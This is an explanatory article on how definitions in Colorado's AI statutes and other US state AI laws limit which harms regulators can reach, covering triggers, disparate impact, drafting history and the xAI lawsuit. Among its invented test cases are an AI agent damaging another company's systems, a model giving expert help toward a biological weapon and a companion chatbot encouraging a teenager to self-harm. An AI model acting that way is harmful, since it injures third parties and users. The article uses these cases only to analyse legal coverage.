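# How definitions in US state AI laws decide which harms regulators can reach

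## How a statutory definition limits what a regulator can reach

State AI laws are statutes and regulations that put duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the businesses and agencies that use them. Congress has not enacted a comprehensive federal framework, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), and state legislators have acted instead. *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) sorts 210 state bills from that year that concerned industry. It was published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy nonprofit that has helped with some of the drafting of state legislation.

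Each state AI law contains definitions, and a company owes a duty under the law only if its product and conduct fit them. Legislators in Colorado, Texas, California, Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and New York have written different definitions, so the same incident can violate one state's AI statute and fall outside another's. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, usually enforces the statute and has to prove that the facts fit its definitions.

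### What an attorney general has to prove

Colorado's legislature passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave the attorney general sole authority to enforce it, and its central duty was to take reasonable care against discrimination. A case on that duty had to meet four conditions, however bad the facts were otherwise. The system had to be "high-risk", which depended on its role in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. The defendant had to be a developer or a deployer doing business in Colorado. The use had to bear on a Colorado resident's access to one of the goods listed in the law, or on its cost or terms. And the harm had to be unlawful discrimination based on a protected trait.

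The failure ends the case under that statute only. Colorado's 2024 act left other legal claims intact, and so does its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A company can comply fully with the 2026 act and still lose a suit under the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law. A harm that falls outside an AI statute may therefore still be unlawful, but the attorney general can't use the tools that the statute provides to address it.

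Under the 2024 act, the attorney general could demand a developer's technical documentation and a deployer's impact assessment. Companies had to prepare these documents only for high-risk systems, so a business that had decided its system was not high-risk would have had none to hand over. Something similar has happened under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) cites an investigation of 391 employers that found 18 posted audit reports and 13 transparency notices. Those figures don't prove evasion, because some of the employers may have used no such tool and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition. Neither an outsider nor a regulator who starts from public postings can tell which explanation applies to a given employer.

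Where drafters put an exception in a statute can also affect who has to prove whether it applies. Colorado's 2024 act had a section of exemptions, including ones for federally approved systems and certain research, and a company that relied on one bore the burden of showing that it qualified. The act's definition of a high-risk system contained further exceptions, for spreadsheets, spell-checkers and some chat tools, but the act did not place the same burden on companies that relied on those. The attorney general had to show that a system was high-risk, and so would presumably also have had to show that the exception did not apply.

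One definition in a law can also undercut another. Virginia's privacy statute regulates decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", and the Code of Virginia's *§ 59.1-575. Definitions* includes decisions about employment opportunities among them. But the same section excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context" from its definition of "consumer". Job applicants are therefore quite possibly not consumers under the statute, even though it lists employment decisions. Colorado's drafters avoided this problem in 2026 by including employees and job applicants in their definition of "consumer".

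Most of the state bills divide their duties between two actors. A *developer* makes an AI system or substantially modifies one, and a *deployer* uses it. Rice and colleagues explain that the duties are split because the developer knows how it trained and tested the system but often cannot see what happens when a customer uses it, while the deployer sees the results but may know nothing about the training. One company can be both. The split is harder to apply to open-source models, since many people, some of them unidentifiable, may have helped make them. The terms also depend on other definitions in the law. Colorado's 2024 act defined "deploy" as using a high-risk system, so someone who used only other AI systems was not a deployer. A person who types a dangerous request into a chatbot at home, for no business purpose, is neither a developer nor a deployer under that wording.

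### Four kinds of trigger

Some fact has to set a legal duty off, and legislators have relied on four kinds.

The most common trigger is the use of a system for a particular purpose, such as a decision about housing or a loan. Of the 210 bills that the Future of Privacy Forum sorted, 41.9% were specific to a use or context, 29.4% were aimed at a particular technology, and 23.8% concerned liability and accountability. With a use trigger, the regulator does not need to find a victim. Colorado's 2026 act, for example, requires a business to give notice before it uses covered technology to influence a decision about a home or a job, whether or not the system is biased. But a use trigger does not apply when nobody is making a decision of the listed kind.

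A *harm* trigger depends on the type of injury. *The Colorado AI Act*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes the 2024 act as focused on one potential harm, bias and discrimination in consequential decisions. If a lender's faulty software turned applicants down at random, the applicants would suffer a loss, but the lender would not have breached its duty of care against discrimination.

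An *intent* trigger requires the regulator to prove a state of mind. The US Transportation Department adopted this standard in its civil rights regulations in June 2026. Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) quotes Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that they now "prohibit only intentional discrimination". The standard is hard to meet in AI cases because courts look for intent in people and companies, so the regulator needs an instruction, an email or a design document that reveals a purpose. When a model has picked up a pattern from old hiring records, that evidence may not exist because nobody intended the result.

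Finally, a duty can depend on the *model or the company*, such as the amount of computation used in training or the developer's revenue. Such duties can apply before anyone has used the model, and they don't require a decision or an injured person. But they don't cover smaller models that can do the same damage. They are also rare. In Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), a wider count that includes bills on government use and task forces, 2.9% of bills concern frontier and foundation models, and 11.7% concern automated decisions and high-risk AI.

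Drafters combine these triggers, and each one they add to a duty narrows it. The duty of care in Colorado's 2024 act applied only where there was both a listed use and a risk of discrimination. The same act also required a business that offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers to disclose that it was AI, even if the system played no part in a consequential decision and posed no risk of discrimination. Whether the act covers a chatbot therefore depends on which duty is at issue.

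### Five test harms

Five invented cases cover most of the ground on which these triggers differ.

1. An employer uses a tool, sold for hiring, that ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. Neither the employer nor the vendor intended this.
2. A landlord's employee pastes rental applications into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks it to rank the tenants. The assistant's terms of use forbid this.
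3. A company gives a task to an AI agent, a system that takes actions over several steps with little human direction. While doing the task, the agent damages another company's computer systems.
4. A user asks a frontier model, a general-purpose model above a threshold set by law, for help towards a biological weapon. The model gives expert help.
5. A teenager spends weeks talking to a companion chatbot, a product made for personal conversation. The chatbot encourages the teenager to self-harm.

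The hiring tool is the case most state drafters had in mind. It easily meets a use trigger but does not meet an intent trigger. The tenant ranking also concerns a listed decision, but the developer prohibited that use, so a definition that depends on what a product is for may exclude the developer and perhaps the landlord too. Colorado's 2026 act has a roughly similar exclusion for chat tools.

The other three involve no decision about anyone's access to a job, a home or a loan. Legislators have tried to address dangers like help with a weapon by regulating the model itself. The damaged computer systems are harder to match to a type of law, because the victim is a company and the agent may run on a model of any size. For the companion chatbot, a regulator would want a law about chatbots. Chatbot bills made up 3.8% of the bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's wider 2025 count.

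### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Whether the hiring tool breaks a discrimination-based law depends on the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. *Disparate impact* means that a practice neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

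*Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a selection tool that accepts 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants. The Black acceptance rate is about 74% of the white rate. Under the "four-fifths rule", a federal guideline for employers (*29 CFR § 1607.4*, 2010), a ratio below 80% points to an adverse impact. The tool would have needed to accept 72% of Black applicants to reach that threshold. The gap looks larger in rejection rates, since the tool rejects 33% of Black applicants, more than three times the 10% rate for white applicants.

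The size of a gap between Black and other applicants' results does not show what caused it. If a manager told the vendor to score Black applicants lower, that is disparate treatment. If the software learned the pattern from past records without anyone knowing, it is only disparate impact, which a law that requires intent would not cover.

A low ratio does not establish a violation by itself, either. Rice and colleagues point out that disparate impact is not automatically unlawful under existing law. A court must still decide whether the practice is discriminatory, and an employer may be able to justify it by the needs of the job. The word "unlawful" brings that inquiry into the AI statutes. Colorado's 2024 definition of algorithmic discrimination covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so the attorney general would have had to win a conventional discrimination argument as part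 of the AI case. Some other proposals used "unlawful or unjustified", which gives a regulator more scope to act.

The four-fifths rule does not cover age, the trait in the first test harm. It concerns race, sex and ethnic group, and the guidelines that contain it, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), do not apply to the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. A regulator would have to show the impact on older applicants by other means. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending lawsuit on nearly the same facts, job applicants allege that a vendor's screening tools discriminated against them. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that Judge Rita Lin had allowed the applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the age act. Workday had argued that the act allows employees, but not applicants, to bring such claims. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court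 refused to let the company appeal the question immediately. The claim is therefore proceeding on the basis of one trial court's ruling.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to enforce disparate-impact rules. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the constitutionality of how the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, has long interpreted disparate-impact law. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, has not changed, and the National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions.

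The word "impact" in a state definition therefore matters more, because it lets the state still bring a kind of case that federal agencies have been ordered to drop. But the definition covers only "unlawful" impact, so the protection depends on other laws. If courts adopted the Justice Department's view, a state attorney general would have to rely on the state's own civil rights statutes.

### Where the vocabulary came from

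State drafters took the idea of regulating important automated decisions from European privacy law. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, a provision of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Courts and regulators must decide which effects are significant. Virginia's legislators adopted the phrase in their 2021 privacy act but defined it by a list: lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, health care and basic necessities. A lawyer can check a list far more quickly than weigh significance, but the definition doesn't cover a decision outside the listed categories, however much it matters to the person concerned. Colorado's 2024 act combined a significance test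 with a list, and a decision had to satisfy both.

The term "high-risk" comes from the EU AI Act. Its classification rule, the European Commission's *Article 6*, applies to safety components of regulated products and to systems in a list of sensitive areas. Those areas include critical infrastructure as well as employment and education, so the European term includes physical danger. By contrast, Colorado's 2024 definition covered only decisions about people.

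Colorado's 2024 act also kept two exceptions from the EU AI Act in nearly the same words. Under Article 6 of the European law, a listed system is not high-risk if it performs "a narrow procedural task" or only detects "decision-making patterns". The Colorado drafters did not copy the European rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Colorado's 2026 act uses another European phrase, "materially influencing", as its main test of coverage.

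The EU and Colorado treat human involvement differently. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that having a person in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the Colorado acts, coverage depends on the part the output plays in the decision. The European wording has not yet been tested in practice, since the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for the listed areas and from August 2028 for products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

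These terms spread from state to state through a working group. In the summer of 2023, lawmakers from nearly thirty states began meeting under Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, and the Future of Privacy Forum facilitated. The legal blog Byte Back (2024) reports seven meetings. The group later grew to over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, according to the Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, and the Forum had stopped coordinating it by February 2025. Members never committed to a single text. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, they promised draft model bills for 2025 and said that a model bill from some members did not imply endorsement by the rest.

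Rice and colleagues found the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" in at least seven proposals in 2024 and some version of "automated decision tool" in at least ten. Drafters using either term tended to settle the same five points: what counts as AI, which areas of life the law covers, how large a part the system must play in the decision, who bears the duties, and what to exempt. They argued most about the system's part in the decision. Industry wanted a test that would exclude calculators and scheduling software. Civil rights groups feared that a narrow test would let a company avoid the law by having an employee rubber-stamp the system's output.

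Maroney and Senator Robert Rodriguez of Colorado then coordinated their drafts. Rodriguez filed his bill on April 10, 2024, and according to Byte Back, it largely tracked the Connecticut text of the time. The Connecticut bill passed the state Senate on April 24 but never got a vote in the House because Governor Ned Lamont had threatened a veto. Colorado's bill passed on May 8, after legislators narrowed its scope by removing "a criminal justice remedy" and "an essential good or service" from the list of consequential decisions. They also cut a section on general-purpose models to narrow the bill's focus and answer stakeholders' objections.

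## Colorado's 2024 act and the high-risk system

The duty of care in Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, depended on several definitions, most of which used another of the defined terms. The attorney general never enforced the act, so no court has interpreted these definitions. The drafting history is still informative because legislators widened the range of AI systems the bill covered and then, within days, narrowed the range of harms.

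### The chain of definitions

As enacted, Colorado's 2024 act defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or content, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Résumé rankers, companion chatbots and agents that run commands on a server all fit this definition. It excluded very little modern software, so nearly all the limits on the act's scope came from its later terms.

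An AI output was a *substantial factor* if it assisted in making a consequential decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The attorney general did not have to prove that it had done so. The definition also covered any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone used "as a basis" for the decision. If a hiring manager read an AI summary of an interview alongside notes from three colleagues, the summary would probably have counted.

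The act defined a *consequential decision* as one that had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer received education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of any of these. A consumer was any individual living in Colorado, so the term covered job applicants and employees but not companies.

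An AI system was *high-risk* if, "when deployed", it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. *Algorithmic discrimination* occurred when the use of an AI system resulted in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of a protected trait. Protected traits included age, race, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded a company's tests of its own system for bias and the use of a high-risk system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

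Under the act's duty of care, a developer had to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but only those arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses". The deployer's duty was not limited to those uses. If a company produced the documents and notices the act required, a court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). A company also had a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk-management framework.

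The act covered less of insurance and financial services, two of its eight areas, than the list suggests. It deemed an insurer "in full compliance" if the insurer was subject to Colorado's separate insurance statute on algorithms and outside data, and it treated a developer whose system the insurer used the same way. Banks and credit unions had a similar exemption, but only if their regulators examined them under rules at least as strict as the act's.

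### Errors and break-ins that affect everyone equally

Every provision that required a company to prevent or report harm from a high-risk system concerned discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management program that identified and mitigated risks of algorithmic discrimination, and had to check each year that the system was not causing such discrimination. If it discovered any, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days, and a developer had a similar deadline. The act imposed no equivalent duty for non-discriminatory errors or for tampering by an intruder.

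Suppose a private college's admissions tool misreads a common transcript format and rejects good applicants of every background at the same rate. The tool is high-risk, but like the lender whose faulty software turns applicants down at random, the college would have had no duty of care over the errors and no duty to report them. The same would be true if someone broke into the tool and changed the scores at random.

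The rejected applicants would still have had some rights, because the act's notice rules applied whether or not the tool discriminated. The college had to tell applicants beforehand that it was using the tool. After a rejection, it had to give the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Applicants who used those rights might well have exposed the transcript problem in their individual cases.

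Some of the required documents also covered accuracy. The developer had to describe the system's limitations and how it had evaluated performance, and the deployer's impact assessment had to include any performance metrics it used. The attorney general could therefore have demanded the college's assessment and learned from it that the tool was often wrong, but would still have had no duty of care to enforce.

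### Four weeks of amendments

The Senate Judiciary Committee did not take up Senator Rodriguez's bill until April 24, 2024, two weeks after he filed it. Hall Evans' *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024) points out that this left exactly two weeks for the rest of the legislative process. Legislators made most of the important changes to the definitions in the first ten days of those two weeks.

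| Element | Introduced bill | Enacted act | Stage of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | "specifically developed and marketed", or substantially modified, for consequential decisions | makes such a decision, or is a substantial factor in it, "when deployed" | Senate committee, April 24 |
| Substantial factor | output that is "a key factor" in a human's decision-making | output that assists and is capable of altering the outcome | Senate committee, April 24 |
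| Listed areas | ten | eight | Senate floor, May 2 |
| General-purpose models | documentation duties for developers | none | Senate floor, May 2 |
| Developer's duty of care | all foreseeable risks of discrimination | risks from "intended and contracted uses" | Senate floor, May 2 |
| Conversational technology | no exemption | conditional exemption | Senate floor, May 2 |
| Algorithmic discrimination | "materially increases the risk of" unlawful treatment or impact | "results in" it | Senate floor, May 3 |

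The committee widened the bill's coverage most by changing the definition of "high-risk." Under the original bill, a developer could largely control whether its product was high-risk by how it designed and advertised it. A general-purpose assistant would have stayed outside the definition even if many landlords used it to choose tenants. The committee's amendment (Colorado General Assembly, *SB205_L.001*, 2024) made the status depend on what the system does in use.

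The same amendment replaced the term "key factor", which the introduced bill illustrated with a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor". Under that wording, an employer could have argued that the AI score was one of six considerations and not a primary one. Under the new wording, that argument fails if the score could have changed the result. The committee also deleted an exception for systems that only "perform a preparatory task" before an assessment. The vendor of a résumé filter might have relied on that exception.

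Senators then began to narrow the bill. The committee had tried to make the two most open-ended areas more precise by replacing "a criminal justice remedy" with a list that included sentencing, parole and release decisions, and "an essential good or service" with utilities such as electricity, water and internet access. Eight days later Rodriguez's own floor amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205_L.003* (2024), deleted both areas. The bill no longer covered a utility's software for deciding whose electricity to cut off, and it would have covered a parole score only if a court had treated parole as an "essential government service".

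A less noticeable edit in that amendment changed how a decision must affect the consumer. Earlier drafts covered effects on a consumer's "access to, or the availability" of a listed good, while the enacted act covered effects on its "provision or denial". An advertising algorithm that never shows a rental listing to older people arguably affects the availability of housing to them, but it is harder to say that anyone has denied them a home.

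Rodriguez's amendment also removed the duties for developers of general-purpose models. From January 2026, these developers would have had to document how they trained and tested a model, record the results of an evaluation, and tell businesses that built on the model about its capabilities and limitations. They would also have needed a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The attorney general could have demanded the documentation in an investigation. These duties applied whether or not a model was used in a consequential decision, so they were the part of the bill most relevant to risks from general-purpose models. But they were disclosure duties, and the section did not require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to withhold a model that had them.

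On May 3, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205_L.005* (2024) replaced "materially increases the risk of" with "results in" in the definition of discrimination. The old wording could cover a system before anyone had suffered unlawful treatment, but the new wording required that someone already had. This did little to weaken the duty of care, which already covered foreseeable *risks* of discrimination. It weakened the deployer's reporting duty more, because a deployer had to report only when it discovered that its system "has caused" algorithmic discrimination. Under the new definition, that meant concluding that something unlawful had already happened, which few companies would volunteer about themselves.

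Some House changes helped regulators. The version the Senate sent to the House required a developer to give deployers a statement of the system's "intended uses". The version before the General Assembly on May 8 required the statement to describe "reasonably foreseeable uses" and known harmful or inappropriate uses. A developer could therefore no longer comply by describing only the uses it approved of.

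The record contains little explanation for these changes, apart from the cut to the general-purpose section. The amendments include no reasons, and the bill's official history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists dates and votes. The Senate adopted the May 3 amendment 33–1 and passed the bill 23–11 the same day, which suggests that many opponents of the bill preferred the narrower text. That amendment also protected developers' security information, so not all 33 votes were necessarily for the change to "results in". The House passed the bill 41–22 on May 8.

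### The exemption for conversational technology

Rodriguez's floor amendment added chat tools to a list of technologies that are not high-risk. The exemption covered technology that communicates in natural language to provide information, make recommendations and answer questions, if it was subject to an "accepted use policy" that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The act did not require the company to enforce its policy. On May 4 a House committee adopted the Colorado General Assembly's *SB205_L.006* (2024), which limited the exemption to technology that communicates "with consumers". This limit probably excluded little, because a consumer was any Colorado resident.

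The technologies on the list, including ChatGPT and its competitors, were exempt "unless" they made a consequential decision, or were a substantial factor in making one, when deployed. The act used the same test to define a high-risk system, so the exemption covered only chatbots that were not high-risk anyway.

On its plain wording, the exemption removed nothing from the definition. Like the entries on spreadsheets and calculators, it may have reassured companies. Courts usually try to give every clause in a statute some effect, so a company could have argued that legislators must have meant to protect ordinary chatbots from at least some claims. But the wording of the exemption's condition is hard to reconcile with that argument.

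The two exceptions from the EU AI Act, for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting decision-making patterns, had a real effect because they lacked this condition. Both depended on what the system was intended to do, so a vendor could rely on its own intentions, much as it could have under the introduced bill.

### The five test harms

The hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower fits the act closely. Its vendor sold it for hiring, so hiring is an intended use, and both the vendor and the employer would have owed a duty of care even though neither meant to discriminate. The attorney general would still have needed to show a risk of *unlawful* impact on older applicants, and *Mobley v. Workday* has not yet settled whether such an impact is unlawful under federal age law.

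The April 24 amendment changes whether the AI assistant that ranks tenants is high-risk. Nobody developed or marketed the assistant for choosing tenants, so under the introduced bill it would not have been high-risk, and neither its developer nor the landlord would have owed the duty of care. Under the enacted wording, the assistant becomes a substantial factor in a housing decision once the landlord uses its ranking as a basis for choosing a tenant, and the landlord becomes a deployer. The exemption for conversational technology then no longer applies, so the assistant's terms of use do not keep it from being high-risk.

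The landlord would have had to notify applicants before the decision, explain a rejection, offer an appeal and take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination. A business with fewer than fifty employees could normally have skipped the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the public statement on its website, but only if it met certain conditions. One was that it used the system for the intended uses its developer had disclosed, which a landlord using an assistant against its terms could not have met. So a landlord with three employees would have had heavier duties after pasting applications into a chatbot than after buying a purpose-built screening product that met the act's other conditions. That incentive is sensible in principle, but a landlord this small may not know what its employee has done, and the attorney general would probably learn of it only from a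 complaint.

The assistant's developer owed a duty of care only for intended and contracted uses, and its terms forbade this one. Its documentation duties are less clear, because they applied to developers of high-risk systems and the definition did not specify whether one customer's misuse made the product high-risk for everyone. On a broad reading, every widely used assistant would have been high-risk, since someone in Colorado has surely used each of them to compare tenants or job applicants. On a narrow reading, each deployment would have been classified separately. The broad reading fits the House's insistence that developers describe "harmful or inappropriate uses", which would mean little if forbidden uses never counted. It would also have reimposed on developers of general-purpose models some of the paperwork that the Senate had just removed.

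The AI agent that damages another company's computers is clearly an AI system, but two other definitions keep it from being high-risk. It may well "decide" to delete files, but that decision is not about providing or denying one of the eight listed goods. The victim is also a company, which cannot be a consumer.

The duty of care would not cover the damage even if the computers belonged to a clinic whose patients lost their appointments as a result. An attorney general could argue that the agent made a decision with a significant effect on the provision of health care to Colorado residents. That reading is strained, and even if a court accepted it, the duty would still concern only discrimination. An outage that affects all the clinic's patients alike is not discrimination. The outcome would be the same if the agent were high-risk for another reason, such as also screening job applicants.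 Its deployer would have had to write an impact assessment, but the assessment did not have to consider damage to strangers' computers. To cover this harm, legislators would therefore have had to extend the duty of care to harms other than discrimination, as well as add infrastructure to the list of consequential decisions.

Under the deleted section on general-purpose models, the company that deployed the agent might have received documentation on the model's limitations, and the attorney general could have demanded that documentation afterwards. But neither the developer nor the deployer would have had a duty to prevent the damage.

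The act did even less about the frontier model that helps a user towards a biological weapon, because that harm involves neither a listed decision nor discrimination. The maker of the companion chatbot would have had to disclose that the product was AI, unless that was obvious to a reasonable person. A teenager who has chosen to talk to an AI companion already knows it is AI, so the disclosure would have done nothing about the encouragement to self-harm.

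### Delay and attempts at revision

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but objected in his signing statement that anti-discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. He urged legislators to revise it before its duties began in February 2026, and he favored a national standard over differing state laws.

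Industry groups concentrated on the same definition. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have replaced "unlawful differential treatment or impact" with "a violation of state or federal anti-discrimination laws". This would have changed the law less than the wording suggests, because "unlawful" already referred to those laws. But it would have removed the word "impact", which suggests that a statistical gap might be enough to meet the definition. In 2025, Senate Bill 318 proposed what Byte Back called a significant change to the definition, but it did not become law.

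Legislators tried again to change the act in a special session in August 2025. One floor amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB004_L.027* (2025), would have replaced the whole act with a "technology-neutral" ban on discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), legislators could agree only to postpone the act's duties to June 30, 2026.

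### The federal challenge

By then the act also had opponents in Washington. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order could not repeal state statutes, but it directed federal agencies to put pressure on states. It also set up an AI Litigation Task Force, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) notes. The administration released a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026.

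The order singled out Colorado's law, warning that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order took that phrase from the act but left out the word before it, "unlawful", which excludes disparities that a company can justify. The act also required reasonable care, not equal results. The criticism still has some force as a prediction about behavior, because a developer that cannot tell in advance which disparities a court will excuse may even out its scores, making them less accurate.

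On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Attorney General Philip Weiser in federal court in Colorado. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. The main one was about free speech. According to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI objected that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026) quotes xAI's allegation that it would have to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice.

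The strength of that argument depends on the definitions. Grok mostly answers questions, and the duty of care did not apply to an answer that played no part in a consequential decision. Even if a customer used Grok to choose tenants, xAI's duty of care would have covered that use only if xAI had intended it or contracted for it. The act also stated that it imposed no obligation that adversely affected First Amendment rights. But because whether a system was high-risk depended on what it did "when deployed," xAI could not control whether its product became high-risk. The act would have required developers of high-risk products to publish statements on how they managed discrimination, and a court could find that this requirement compels speech.

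The company also argued that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. The vagueness claim has some support in the text, because much depended on whether an output was "capable of altering" a decision. The second claim looks weaker, because the act applied to companies doing business in Colorado and protected only Colorado residents.

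Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case and filed a complaint alleging that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The exclusion for increasing diversity is an obvious target for such a claim because it allowed a company to consider protected traits for that purpose, while the rest of the act required the company to guard against disadvantaging people because of those traits.

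The state did not defend the definitions at this stage. *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that Attorney General Weiser's office declined to comment. Weiser then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines and cancel a hearing. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued an order that, according to Bloomberg's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), barred penalties and investigations for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Chung did not rule on the merits of xAI's arguments.

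The legislature has since replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. Mills treats the suspension as a threat to the replacement's January 1, 2027, start date. That is doubtful because the April order concerned the 2024 act, and xAI would presumably have to amend its complaint to challenge a statute with different definitions.

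## Colorado's 2026 replacement

Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on May 14, 2026, thirteen days after its introduction. Most of the bargaining had already happened in a working group that Polis formed, with members from technology companies, other businesses, labor and the legal profession. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that legislators then made few changes. The bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to its official history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

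The new act's central term is *covered ADMT*, which means automated decision-making technology that someone uses to materially influence a consequential decision. To materially influence a decision, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act does not use the terms "high-risk" or "algorithmic discrimination".

The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on November 20. The new act's repeal of the 2024 act also takes effect only in January, and it does not separately postpone the 2024 duties, which were due to begin on June 30. Read literally, the 2024 act therefore applied for the second half of 2026. Few people seem to have read it that way. Zweifel-Keegan calls the 2024 act "never implemented", and the April court order had already suspended its enforcement.

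### Notice and review in place of a duty of care

The 2026 act drops the duty of care, the risk-management program and the impact assessments that the 2024 act required of deployers. A deployer must instead tell people before it uses covered ADMT to influence a decision about them. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction, such as a link on a job posting, is enough.

If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has thirty days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the decision, and must not "default to the system output".

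Deployers owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 standard was technical feasibility, as ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) notes, so an employer that rejects thousands of applicants may now be able to argue that individual reviews cost too much. The right of correction is also limited, since it lets an applicant correct a wrong employment date but not a prediction or a score.

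The 2024 act also entitled a rejected person to the principal reasons for the decision. The 2026 act requires only a description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would restore the right to those reasons.

The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports that Representative Jennifer Bacon, a sponsor, explained the change to a House committee. She said the sponsors had decided that developers should explain their systems to the businesses that use them more than to the attorney general. That makes sense for a business that needs to know a tool's limits, but it leaves the attorney general with less to examine. Developers and deployers must keep three years of records that demonstrate compliance, such as version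 numbers and change logs, but the act does not require anyone to measure a tool's accuracy or check it for bias.

One advantage for a regulator is that none of the remaining duties depends on discrimination. The private college whose admissions tool misreads transcripts would still have to notify applicants, let them correct the data and, where commercially reasonable, review their rejections.

### Decisions, actions and prices

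Technology counts as ADMT if it processes personal data and uses computation to generate an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It does not have to be AI, so a fixed formula that scores borrowers on income and debt could qualify. That formula probably would not have met the 2024 definition, which required a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs. The personal data requirement narrows the definition, so software that inspects buildings or writes code is not ADMT if it processes no data about people.

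A consequential decision is a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer. The word "action" matters when software completes a process without anyone making an identifiable decision. If an AI agent closes a rental application because a document is missing, a landlord can't easily escape the act by arguing that nobody decided to reject the applicant. But the action still has to be about a consumer, and the person has to be seeking or receiving something in one of seven domains:

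- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits

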